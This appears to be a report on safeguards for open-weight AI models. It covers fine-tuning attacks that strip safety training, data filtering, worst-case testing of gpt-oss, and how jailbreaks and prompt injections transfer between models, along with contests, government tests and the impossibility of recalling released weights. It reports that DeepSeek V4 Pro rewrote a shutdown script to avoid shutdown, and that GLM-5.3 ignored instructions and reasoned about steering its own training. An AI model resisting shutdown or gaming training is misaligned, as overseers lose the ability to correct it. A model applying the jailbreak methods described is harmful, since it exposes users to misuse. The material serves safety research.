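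Hossain and colleagues tested seven of these defences on three models, and none withstood a full-strength attack without ruining the model's abilities. Four of the seven left the average harmfulness score within 0.04 of an unprotected model's, at least on the two models that already had safety training. Two others cut the Llama models' scores on the general test from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, about the level of guessing, and the attacks still mostly worked.

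The best known of the seven is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024. In a version they released, TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the protected model scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 without TAR. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from failing to follow the answer format. Few companies would release a model so much worse than the one they started with.

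The defences worked better against a weaker attack, which used less training and mostly harmless data. After the researchers tuned one defence, it cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such defences might therefore stop people who give up quickly. They would do little against someone who kept trying, and that person could then share the modified model.

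Outsiders, mostly from universities and FAR.AI, did this testing. They thanked the non-profit Center for AI Safety for computing power, and their other supporters included the Canadian and German governments and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Their results gave developers good reason not to rely on defences that had looked strong in their inventors' own tests, though the work did not make any model safer. Without it, a developer would have had to discover the weaknesses itself, or might have released a dangerous model believing its safeguards would last.

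### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Safeguards that developers add at the end of training leave most of a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to restore access to it. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep models from learning dangerous information. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some of the models, they removed documents related to biological threats from the training data.

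Their filter first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. The strictest version discarded everything else. In a milder version, a small model trained to recognise dangerous material let some harmless documents back in during the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

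On one form of the biology test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then trained them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid those added safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

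A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information it encounters later, for instance in a document it finds through a search tool. Adding a safeguard after training helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood the researchers' strongest attack. Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to talk into bad behaviour. A model needs no specialised knowledge to be rude or obliging, whereas knowledge of advanced virology comes from relatively few documents, which can be filtered out.

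The researchers came from EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They developed the filters on processors donated by CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, and ran the attacks on a publicly run British computing cluster. Charity, government and a private company all supported research that any developer could use.

### How long filtering lasts

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands more. They thought an attacker would find it harder to get good training data than to run more steps. The harmless WMDP questions and accompanying documents had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

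*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) tests how well filtering holds up when the missing data is available. The researchers trained models on protein sequences instead of ordinary text and left out viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size, but they remained about as good at predicting other proteins. Training the models on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and this took only about $80 of computing time even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

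The same researchers estimated that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if suitable data were available. This greatly weakens the original result. Filtering was ten times as durable as the alternatives, but it is still cheap to reverse. The remaining protection depends on how hard the missing material is to find and whether the attacker knows how to train a model. The AI Security Institute took part in both studies, so it helped publish evidence against a safeguard it had helped develop.

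Other 2026 work tried to make filtering more precise or more durable. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In medicine, their largest filtered model was only as good as an unfiltered one trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The models remained about as good at other subjects, and the researchers could still train them to refuse medical questions.

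*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to store sensitive knowledge in separate parts of a model. A developer could remove those parts before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for users it trusts. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a part worked about as well as filtering the training data. One training run could also produce five versions of a model, while filtering would need five runs. However, the study tested only small attacks, and the researchers expected that someone with much more data or computing power could recover some of the missing knowledge, as with filtering.

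In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. Their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone (0.10 million). For the smallest model, the ratio was about 3. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's training data. Suppression also made the models somewhat worse at biology, which is closely related to medicine.

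The figure of 0.10 million tokens is not directly comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* because the two studies used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a small model predicted medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well a larger one answered questions about biological threats. A model may pick up the style and vocabulary of a subject long before it can answer hard questions about it. Researchers have not agreed on a common test for filtering, so a claim that it lasts a certain number of tokens means little without details of the experiment.

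### Who can filter a model

Filtering has to happen before training, so only the developer can apply it to its own model. An outsider who wanted a filtered version of Llama would have to train a new model from scratch, as EleutherAI did with its much smaller ones, and would then be a developer too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* divides technical safeguards into five stages: choosing the training data, training, evaluation, deployment, and monitoring after release. Outsiders can contribute directly to the later stages, but they can influence the choice of training data only by offering methods and advice.

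Outsiders have done much of this research. Neil Rathi and some of Roland's co-authors work at Anthropic, while Glarou and Jaggi work at EPFL, a Swiss university. Their research could save an open-weight developer from having to invent its own method, but the developer would still have to decide what to remove, run the filter and check the result. Filtering takes little computing power, but Casper describes doing it accurately on a very large dataset as extremely hard. In this case, outsiders' research could replace some of a developer's own research while giving the developer more safety work to do.

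It is hard to tell whether developers have adopted this. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several had mentioned filtering harmful content, but that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results. Outsiders can test a released model for dangerous knowledge, but without the training data they can't easily tell whether the model lacks that knowledge because of careful filtering or because it is less capable.

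### OpenAI's test of a worsened gpt-oss

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years, OpenAI carried out the most thorough published test of what an attacker could do with such a model. The company delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff made a nearly finished version as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, and they used OpenAI's own training software and some of its private data.

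The worsened model refused almost no requests. Overall, it still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, it was generally the most capable of the open-weight models tested, though usually by a small margin. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four further tests. On these, the worsened model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model with web access. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available and decided to release it.

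This comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI had not made the rival open models more dangerous in the same way. But OpenAI also set its own threshold and had a commercial interest in the answer. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that no outside body oversaw the decision and that comparing new models with existing ones sets a moving target. If every developer may add a little to what is already available, the small additions can add up to a large one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out the same danger in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models.

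The study also includes a less encouraging result for filtering. OpenAI had filtered harmful material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it took from several biological datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the data is much milder than trying to remove a subject. But it suggests that we can't infer much about a model's knowledge from a developer's statement that it reduced such data.

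Outsiders could not have done this work before the release, because they had neither the weights nor OpenAI's training software, and few could have spent millions of dollars on an attack. SecureBio could take part before the release because OpenAI chose to involve it. OpenAI's public challenge to find flaws in gpt-oss began only once the weights were available. An outsider could repeat much of the test on the released model, but a bad result would come too late to keep the weights private.

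Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, according to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting tests comparable to OpenAI's. Outsiders did not supply the missing tests either. Tse and colleagues, in a framework that an open-weight developer helped to write, now call worst-case testing necessary before any open-weight release at the frontier. In December 2026, DeepSeek promised to test models without the filters on its servers. This would be a weaker check than OpenAI's if the refusals trained into the weights stay in place during the test.

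## Attacks found on open-weight models that also work on closed ones

Someone who has a model's weights can also use them to develop attacks on models whose weights they don't have, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude. If an attack found on an open model works on a closed one, attackers can use it there, and the closed model's developer can use outsiders' research on the open model to strengthen its defences.

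### How researchers measure transfer

A transfer experiment needs a source model, a target model, a set of harmful requests and a rule for counting success. Researchers use the source model to develop a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. They then try the jailbreak on the target with each harmful request. If the target gives harmful answers to 30 of 200 requests, the transfer rate is 15%.

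Small changes in method can change that figure a lot. Suppose researchers try five jailbreaks on each request and count the attack as successful if any of them works. If each jailbreak has an independent 15% chance of working, the reported rate is 56%. Testing only jailbreaks that worked on the source model also raises the rate.

Measured transfer also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Angell, Brinkmann and He warned in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025) that weaker automated judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful. Studies that use such judges overstate transfer.

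### The 2023 attack

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that attacks found on open models could also work on the best-known closed models of the time. They used the weights of the open model families Vicuna and Guanaco to search automatically for strings of text that would make a model comply with many different requests. They then tested the strings on closed models with 388 harmful requests.

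At least one of their four strings worked for 86.6% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 46.9% of those to GPT-4. Without the strings, GPT-3.5 answered 1.8% of the requests and GPT-4 answered 8.0%. With the strings, Google's PaLM-2 answered 66.0%, although the researchers gave it eight chances to produce a harmful answer to each prompt. Anthropic's Claude 1 answered 47.9%, but Claude 2 answered only 2.1%.

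Zou and colleagues suspected that the attacks worked so well on GPT-3.5 because they were developed partly on Vicuna, which had been trained on ChatGPT's answers and so imitated GPT-3.5. Claude's website seemed to screen prompts before they reached the model, which may have lowered the attacks' success rate on Claude. The researchers also noticed that a longer search could make an attack string transfer less well, probably because the string became too specific to the models used to find it.

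### Results on newer models

The 2023 method has since become much less effective against OpenAI's models. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that it succeeded on 31.33% of requests to GPT-4.1 and none to GPT-5. The success rates of two other methods, which query the target model directly and don't use any model's weights, fell from 41% and 43% on GPT-4.1 to zero on GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore seems harder to attack in general, so the 2023 method's failure doesn't show that GPT-5 has less in common with open models. The paper's own method still succeeded on 18.67% of requests to GPT-5.

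Other recent results vary widely. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. They developed attacks on a small Qwen model and tested only the successful ones for transfer. *JailBound* (2026) tested jailbreaks developed on a larger Qwen model. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained an automated attacker to hold whole conversations with an open model, then tried it on closed models from the same company.

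| Study | Source model | Target model | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% |
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9–7.7% |
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Larger Qwen3 models | 22–36% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-5.1 | 32.9% |
| *Not All Turns Matter* | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o | 71.1% |
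| *Not All Turns Matter* | Google's Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.2% |

The last two rates are high partly because an attacker that holds a conversation can adjust to the target's replies. How closely the models are related also seems to matter. The attacker trained on gpt-oss-20b succeeded 84% of the time against that model, while one trained on a Qwen model succeeded only 43% of the time. A company that publishes a relative of its closed model may therefore be giving attackers a particularly good model to practise on.

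The 2023 method now transfers far less often, at least to GPT-5, but newer methods still transfer. In *JailBound*, GPT-5.1 did slightly worse against the attack than the older GPT-4.1. All of these closed models have newer successors, which may have different transfer rates.

### Why some attacks transfer and others don't

Angell and colleagues tested whether the same jailbreaks work on similar models. They tried 33 jailbreaks with 313 harmful requests on 20 open models. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 others whose internal representations in a given model were most similar. Two models counted as more similar the more their lists overlapped. Jailbreaks transferred well between all the most similar pairs of models, and between some less similar pairs.

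They then made models more similar by training one on another's answers to harmless questions. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks developed on the imitator became more effective against the original. Better refusals might not prevent this, because the imitator can be trained without the original's answers to harmful requests. But all of these models were open, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work against a hosted model with filters around it.

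Models trained on similar data can still have different weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 small models, three trained on each of 25 datasets, and gave two copies of each the same safety training. They then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Two copies of the same original model had almost the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984 between their failure rates. The correlation was 0.811 for models trained separately on the same data and 0.779 for models trained on different data.

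A correlation of 0.779 is still high, partly because some jailbreaks work on nearly every model. But the most effective of 91 types of jailbreak was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs trained separately on the same data. So an outsider who finds the best attack on an open model has probably not found the best attack on a closed one, or even on the same developer's next model. The models had at most 1 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

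*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why an attack's form affects whether it transfers between models. If two models give the same output for every input but represent the information differently inside, altered text affects both in the same way, but the same change made directly to their internal activity affects them differently. If the second model's representation is a random rotation of the first's, the average size of the transferred effect is about √(2/πH) of the original, where H is the number of internal dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%.

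The researchers found that attacks that directly alter a language model's internal activity mostly failed to transfer to other models, except between models with closely matching representations. Such attacks require the target model's weights, so being able to carry them out on open-weight models gives an attacker little help against closed ones.

It is less clear whether image attacks transfer to closed models. Two earlier studies failed to transfer jailbreaks hidden in images between models that read both images and text. But *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. Success meant misleading the model about what an image showed, which is easier than making it answer a harmful request.

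### Attacks also travel from closed models to open ones

The largest recent test of transfer came from a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 open and closed models. The organisers then took 2,679 successful attacks and retried each one on all the models.

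None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's open Qwen3 VL succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that overcame strong safeguards usually overcame weak ones too. Participants could copy a successful attack from one model to another, which may have inflated these rates, and the sample of Opus 4.5 attacks is small. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, also found that several methods worked better on the model they were transferred to than on the original, and suggests that this happens when the original is more capable or better protected.

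Publishing an attack on a closed model may therefore endanger users of open ones. A person who wants harmful answers from an open model hardly needs such an attack, because they can download a copy without safeguards. Prompt injection is different because its victim is an ordinary user whose agent reads a malicious email, and that user needs a model that resists the attack.

### Who can act on the findings

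Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publishing. The New York Times (2023) reported that they held back some of their attack strings to limit misuse. According to WIRED, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic blocked the published strings but had no general defence. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent WIRED new strings that worked on ChatGPT. Meta could use the findings to improve its next Llama model, but it could not block strings on copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

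Closed developers can respond quickly. When CAISI, a US government institute that tests AI models, found a way to hijack ChatGPT's agent about half the time, OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. But CAISI had attacked the product itself, partly through ordinary software flaws, so the case shows how fast a hosted system can change, not that open weights helped. The 2023 disclosure is better evidence of such a benefit, but it led to a narrow repair that soon proved inadequate.

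A hosted model can also be taken offline because of a jailbreak. The US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch over an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. The article argues that outside researchers still lack effective ways to report jailbreaks.

OpenAI left the work of making its open models more resistant to jailbreaks largely to others. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the models resist known jailbreaks about as well as the closed o4-mini, and notes that developers can fine-tune them to resist any others they encounter. Each business running its own copy would have to notice the problem and do the training itself, whereas OpenAI can fix ChatGPT once for all its users.

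Research on open models can benefit rival developers, as it did in the Gray Swan competition. The organisers gave partner laboratories all the attacks on their own models and on the open-weight ones. They name OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta among those partners, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose open models were also in the competition. They did publish 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model, and Alibaba could use those. But a closed developer could learn from attacks on Qwen without Alibaba's users getting a safer model, so counting all outside research on an open model towards its safety would overstate the benefit to its users.

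### Whether open weights help attackers or defenders more

After the 2023 attack, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* warned that one open model "can jeopardize the security of many other AI systems". Two of the researchers behind the attack worked at the Center. The attack's 2023 success rates support the warning, as do recent rates for closely related models. Practicing on an open model also helps attackers avoid detection, which success rates don't measure. A company can notice someone sending thousands of suspicious prompts to its servers and close the account, but it can't see what people do with an open model on their own computers.

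Attackers can do a lot without open weights, though. Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 write prompt injections and improve them by watching how the target responded. When GPT-5 was also the target, these attacks succeeded nearly 5% of the time, compared with under 1% for those developed on open models. With four separate attempts, at least one succeeded on 30% of the tasks. Even against the small Qwen model, the method that only read the target's responses succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 24% for the one that used its weights. AI Frontiers describes research that combined simple public techniques and found dozens or hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

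A more hopeful reading is that outsiders find weaknesses common to many models sooner when they can study some of those models freely. Cisco, which sells security products, first tested eight open models and found that attacks spread over several messages worked two to ten times as often as single prompts. It then found the same pattern in closed models, where the longer attacks had success rates of 7.9–88.3%, compared with 2.2–64.9% for single prompts (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Cisco could have tested the closed models first, so testing the open ones gave an early warning but was not essential to the discovery.

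Defenders can also use transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) proposes trying a prompt on small models before it reaches the main one, and treating a harmful answer as a warning. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that makes an open model less useful for developing attacks. Adding it to a Llama model reduced the success of transferred attacks on closed models by 4.33% on average. An open developer's safety work would then protect its competitors' users a little, although attackers could keep developing attacks on an older copy.

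The results don't show how much of GPT-5's improvement came from outsiders' research on open models, or whether that research let OpenAI do less of its own. GPT-5's resistance to the 2023 method also fits the hopeful reading, since OpenAI had known about that attack for two years. But GPT-5 resisted methods developed without open weights as well, and OpenAI does its own testing and training against jailbreaks.

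## Organised outside testing, and what follows when a released model cannot be recalled

Much of the public evidence about faults in open-weight models comes from organised exercises, such as prize contests, government evaluations and tests that developers commission. The organisers usually state who did the testing and when, which makes it easier to see who paid for it and whether the developer changed anything afterwards.

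### OpenAI's prize contest

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it offered $500,000 in prizes to people who could find previously unreported vulnerabilities in the model. Weedon (2025) explained in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that OpenAI wanted problems such as hidden aims, deliberate underperformance on tests, or data leaks through a model's tools, and put less emphasis on familiar ones such as misinformation.

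The contest attracted more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). MCML is a German research centre, and one of its teams finished in the top 20. The ten winners included Holistic AI, a company that sells software for overseeing AI systems. The prize money averaged about $830 per entry, though most entrants got nothing. If an entry took 40 hours, which is only a guess, OpenAI paid about $21 an hour for specialist testing.

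In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, the entrant ndurner singled out a project by Charles Ye and a colleague. They got past gpt-oss's rules by adding invented reasoning about those rules to the prompt. They then examined the model's internal activity, which required access to the weights, and found that it represented the forged text much like its own reasoning. The finding also applied to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models, so OpenAI could have used it to protect customers who never used gpt-oss.

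It is unclear whether OpenAI did so. The company had said that every new issue could become a reusable test. Weedon asked it to publish more about which findings led to changes and which were only documented. ndurner's account of the closing event describes what entrants found but mentions no correction to the model.

OpenAI designed the contest to add to its own testing. It had already finished its worst-case test, and it asked outsiders to find faults that nobody knew about yet.

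### A security company's comparison

Cisco staff tested eight open models from eight developers for *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025). They sent each model 1,024 single-prompt attacks, which succeeded 13% of the time on average. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded 64% of the time, with rates ranging from 26% for a Google Gemma model to 93% for Mistral Large 2.

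The researchers attribute much of this range to developers' priorities, because Google emphasises safety while Meta and Alibaba leave more of it to application makers. That may be right, but model size could also matter. The Gemma model has only 1 billion parameters and the Llama model 70 billion, and a very small model may follow a long, manipulative conversation less well and so be harder to sway. An automated judge scored the answers, and the researchers acknowledged that it could make mistakes.

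Cisco used its own commercial testing product and recommended that organisations buy "professional AI security solutions", so it had a reason to present the results as alarming. Still, every model did worse against the longer attacks. The study also quotes Mistral's documentation for Large 2, where Mistral stated that the model had no moderation mechanism. Mistral had stated the same in its note on its first model.

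### Government tests

CAISI, the US government's testing institute, can test an open-weight model without the developer's help. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It published the results about three weeks after Z.ai released the model.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved writing code to exploit real software flaws. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. However, none of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on it. Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyberattacks, hijacking or safeguards. It may have run such tests privately, but the public learned about these risks from a government institute.

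CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, worked faster on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service from 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. K3 never got arbitrary code to run on a target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploit-writing tasks or the simulated attack.

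Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to Anzen Research, which ran its own audit of K3. The findings on capability may have made releasing them reasonable, but four days would have been very little time to retrain the safeguards, even if Moonshot had wanted to.

Governments test according to their own priorities. CAISI's evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, covered its abilities and censorship but not its safeguards. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models did cover security, and CAISI reported that the models were more vulnerable to agent hijacking than leading American ones. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, President Trump's AI plan requires federal testing of advanced Chinese models. Developers in other countries, such as Mistral, can't count on the same attention.

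### Repeated tests of one DeepSeek model

Several groups tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro during 2026, so the model can be followed over time. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), which researchers at FAR.AI published in May, found that the April version refused every harmful request made directly. But with any of three simple jailbreaks, it complied at least 98% of the time in every area tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

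Someone had already posted one of the three on social media as an attack on DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and it worked on V4 Pro without any changes. DeepSeek had therefore released a new model with a flaw that outsiders had already made public. The FAR.AI researchers ran their tests on DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could have blocked the known prompt at any time.

DeepSeek released another version in August and commissioned Concordia AI to test it. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found this version substantially safer than the April one. But jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails outside the model restored 18 to 47 of those points.

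Concordia also gave the model tasks in which a script would shut it down. The model rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of the relevant cases without the external guardrails, and in 12% with them. It often showed signs of recognising this kind of test, so it might behave better or worse when nothing suggests a test. A month earlier, another Chinese safety group had also found that DeepSeek's latest model had better controls than earlier ones but could still disable shutdown software, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The agreement makes it less likely that the result came from a quirk of Concordia's set-up.

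DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and gave up any right to review or block the findings. Even so, Concordia may hope for more commissions, and it has worked with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the comparison models. Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that DeepSeek did not respond when the South China Morning Post asked about the results. Although outsiders designed and ran the test, it counts as part of DeepSeek's own safety investment because the company paid for it.

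The safer August version came out after FAR.AI's May report, but the report might not have prompted the improvements, since DeepSeek could have planned them before May.

### GLM-5.3 before and after its release

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted service in the summer of 2026 and withheld the weights for about two weeks so that selected security partners could test it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also published the model's scores on two tests of cyber ability. Z.ai had not done this for GLM-5.2, so outside testing evidently did not lead it to publish less. CAISI's July assessment may have encouraged the change, but so may the new model's much greater ability to attack software.

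The two weeks did not produce strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and reported that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards, though filters outside the Claude models may account for some of the difference. In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. The model also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

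*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes behaviour that Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, came across while reading transcripts from routine tests. The model occasionally reasoned about how its answers might be used to train later models. For example, it considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. In the cases the laboratory saw, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it took to be its developer's. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals.

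Apollo published the finding so that researchers could study the behaviour and developers would know to look for it. Its best guess was that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during training. Testing that guess properly would require training records, which published weights don't include.

### How much of this was volunteer work

Volunteers did little of this testing. Government employees at CAISI and UK AISI tested the Kimi and GLM models, and company employees did the testing at Cisco, Anthropic and Irregular. FAR.AI and Apollo are specialist research organisations, and DeepSeek paid Concordia for its testing.

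The gpt-oss contest comes closest to the community effort that open-weight developers describe. Thousands of people took part with no promise of pay, and jurors from leading AI companies gave their time for free. But some entrants were academics or company employees whose employers stood to benefit from a good result, and OpenAI used prize money to attract and organise the effort.

The developer didn't pay most of the testers, so they still count as outside contributors. Outsiders therefore test open models and find serious faults. But there is little sign that volunteers would take over if governments or security companies lost interest. The most technical tests need many processors, specialist knowledge and weeks of work.

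### From a report to a corrected model

To make the model itself safer, someone has to report a fault to the developer. Many software projects have a security team that expects such reports. A contest provides something similar, but only until it closes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in which participants attacked OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and used dedicated software to submit their findings to a panel of judges. Public databases also record faults. AVID (2026), for example, lists a Kimi K2 model that passed only 98 of 256 automated checks for one kind of prompt injection. The entry is useful to anyone choosing a model, but it doesn't ensure that Moonshot, Kimi K2's developer, will act on it.

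Security researchers usually report a software flaw privately and give the maintainers time to fix it before attackers hear about it. This makes less sense for weights that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI reports a flaw to the developer if the developer can patch it, and otherwise tells the wider community. Publishing a flaw warns users who might otherwise trust the model, but it also alerts attackers to a weakness that will remain in the old copies.

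The developer then has to confirm the report, which is harder than with software because a model's answers vary. Cisco's researchers warned that repeating their tests might not give identical results. The same weights can also behave differently on different servers, so a developer that receives a report about a hosted copy has to establish whether the fault is in its weights. Anzen Research cautioned that some of its figures for Kimi K3 reflected the hosting company's filters as well as the model. CAISI ran GLM models itself and noted that tests through a hosting company might turn out differently. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up GLM-5.2 correctly.

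Correcting a confirmed fault in a model usually means training it further, which can alter abilities that nobody meant to change, unlike a change to one line of code. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, partly to make it better at finding software flaws. This also unintentionally raised the model's score for exploiting flaws from 24% to 54%. Z.ai was adding abilities rather than correcting a fault, but the example shows why a developer needs to repeat its dangerous-capability tests after retraining, even for a narrow correction.

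Next, the developer has to publish the new weights. Developers do release improved versions, and V4 Pro's August version appeared less than four months after the April version. But such a release typically combines many changes, while a good software patch identifies the flaw it corrects. Users of V4 Pro could learn from Concordia that the new version was safer overall, but someone would have to test the old V3.2 jailbreak to find out whether the new version resisted it.

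Finally, hosts and users have to adopt the new version. Web browsers install most security updates automatically, but a business that runs its own model must download a very large file, check that its application still works and perhaps pay for more computing power. If it has fine-tuned the old version, it must repeat that training on the new one and test the result. A company whose chatbot works well may see little reason to do all this for a flaw that none of its customers has noticed.

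Download counts can't show how quickly people switch to a safer version of a model, because they record when someone downloads a model but not when they stop using it. TechRepublic reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by more than 1,000% since January 2025 despite the flaws that CAISI found, but that figure came from the same CAISI evaluation that announced the flaws, so it can't show how users reacted to them. Services that rent access to many models could provide better evidence. OpenRouter counted 97.5 million queries to DeepSeek V3.1 in the four weeks after its release, and similar counts for each older version would show how fast its use on the service declined after a safer one appeared. These counts would still leave out models run on private computers.

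### Why the developer cannot recall it

A developer can remove a model from its official page but can't delete other people's copies. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) warned that nobody can recall future open-weight models or effectively restrict access to them. Weedon pointed out that OpenAI gave up the power to revoke access when it released gpt-oss. Each safety-stripped version also has 2.4 compressed copies on average, and none of them changes when the developer corrects the original.

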